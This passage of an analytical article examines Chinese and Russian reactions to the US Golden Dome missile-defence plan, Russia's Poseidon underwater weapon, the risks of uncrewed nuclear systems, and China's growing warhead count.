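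In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, China and Russia called the project deeply destabilising and complained that it rejected the link between offensive and defensive arms. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which the United States left in 2002, had rested on that link, because limits on defences made it easier for each side to accept limits on offensive missiles. After President Trump presented the plan on 20 May 2025, Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, said it increased the risk of turning space into a battlefield and urged the United States to abandon it. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was milder, calling it a sovereign matter for the United States, but he said it would require talks about strategic stability. Trump's order of January 2025 described the shield as a defence against any foreign attack from the air, and said the United States would also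 secure its ability to retaliate.

Official complaints are weak evidence of real fear, since they are easy to make and both countries are developing missile defences of their own. The weapons they build are better evidence. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as answers to US missile defence, including Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that no interceptor in the air or in space could stop. Horowitz counts Poseidon among the uncrewed nuclear weapons that could make accidents more likely. He links Russia's interest in such systems to its weakness in conventional forces, which probably played a part alongside the wish to counter US missile defence.

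A safer option for China is to build and hide more missiles and leave the decisions to people. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Golden Dome gives China a reason to continue a build-up that was already under way. China's arsenal grew from about 500 warheads to about 600 in the year before Trump ordered the shield.
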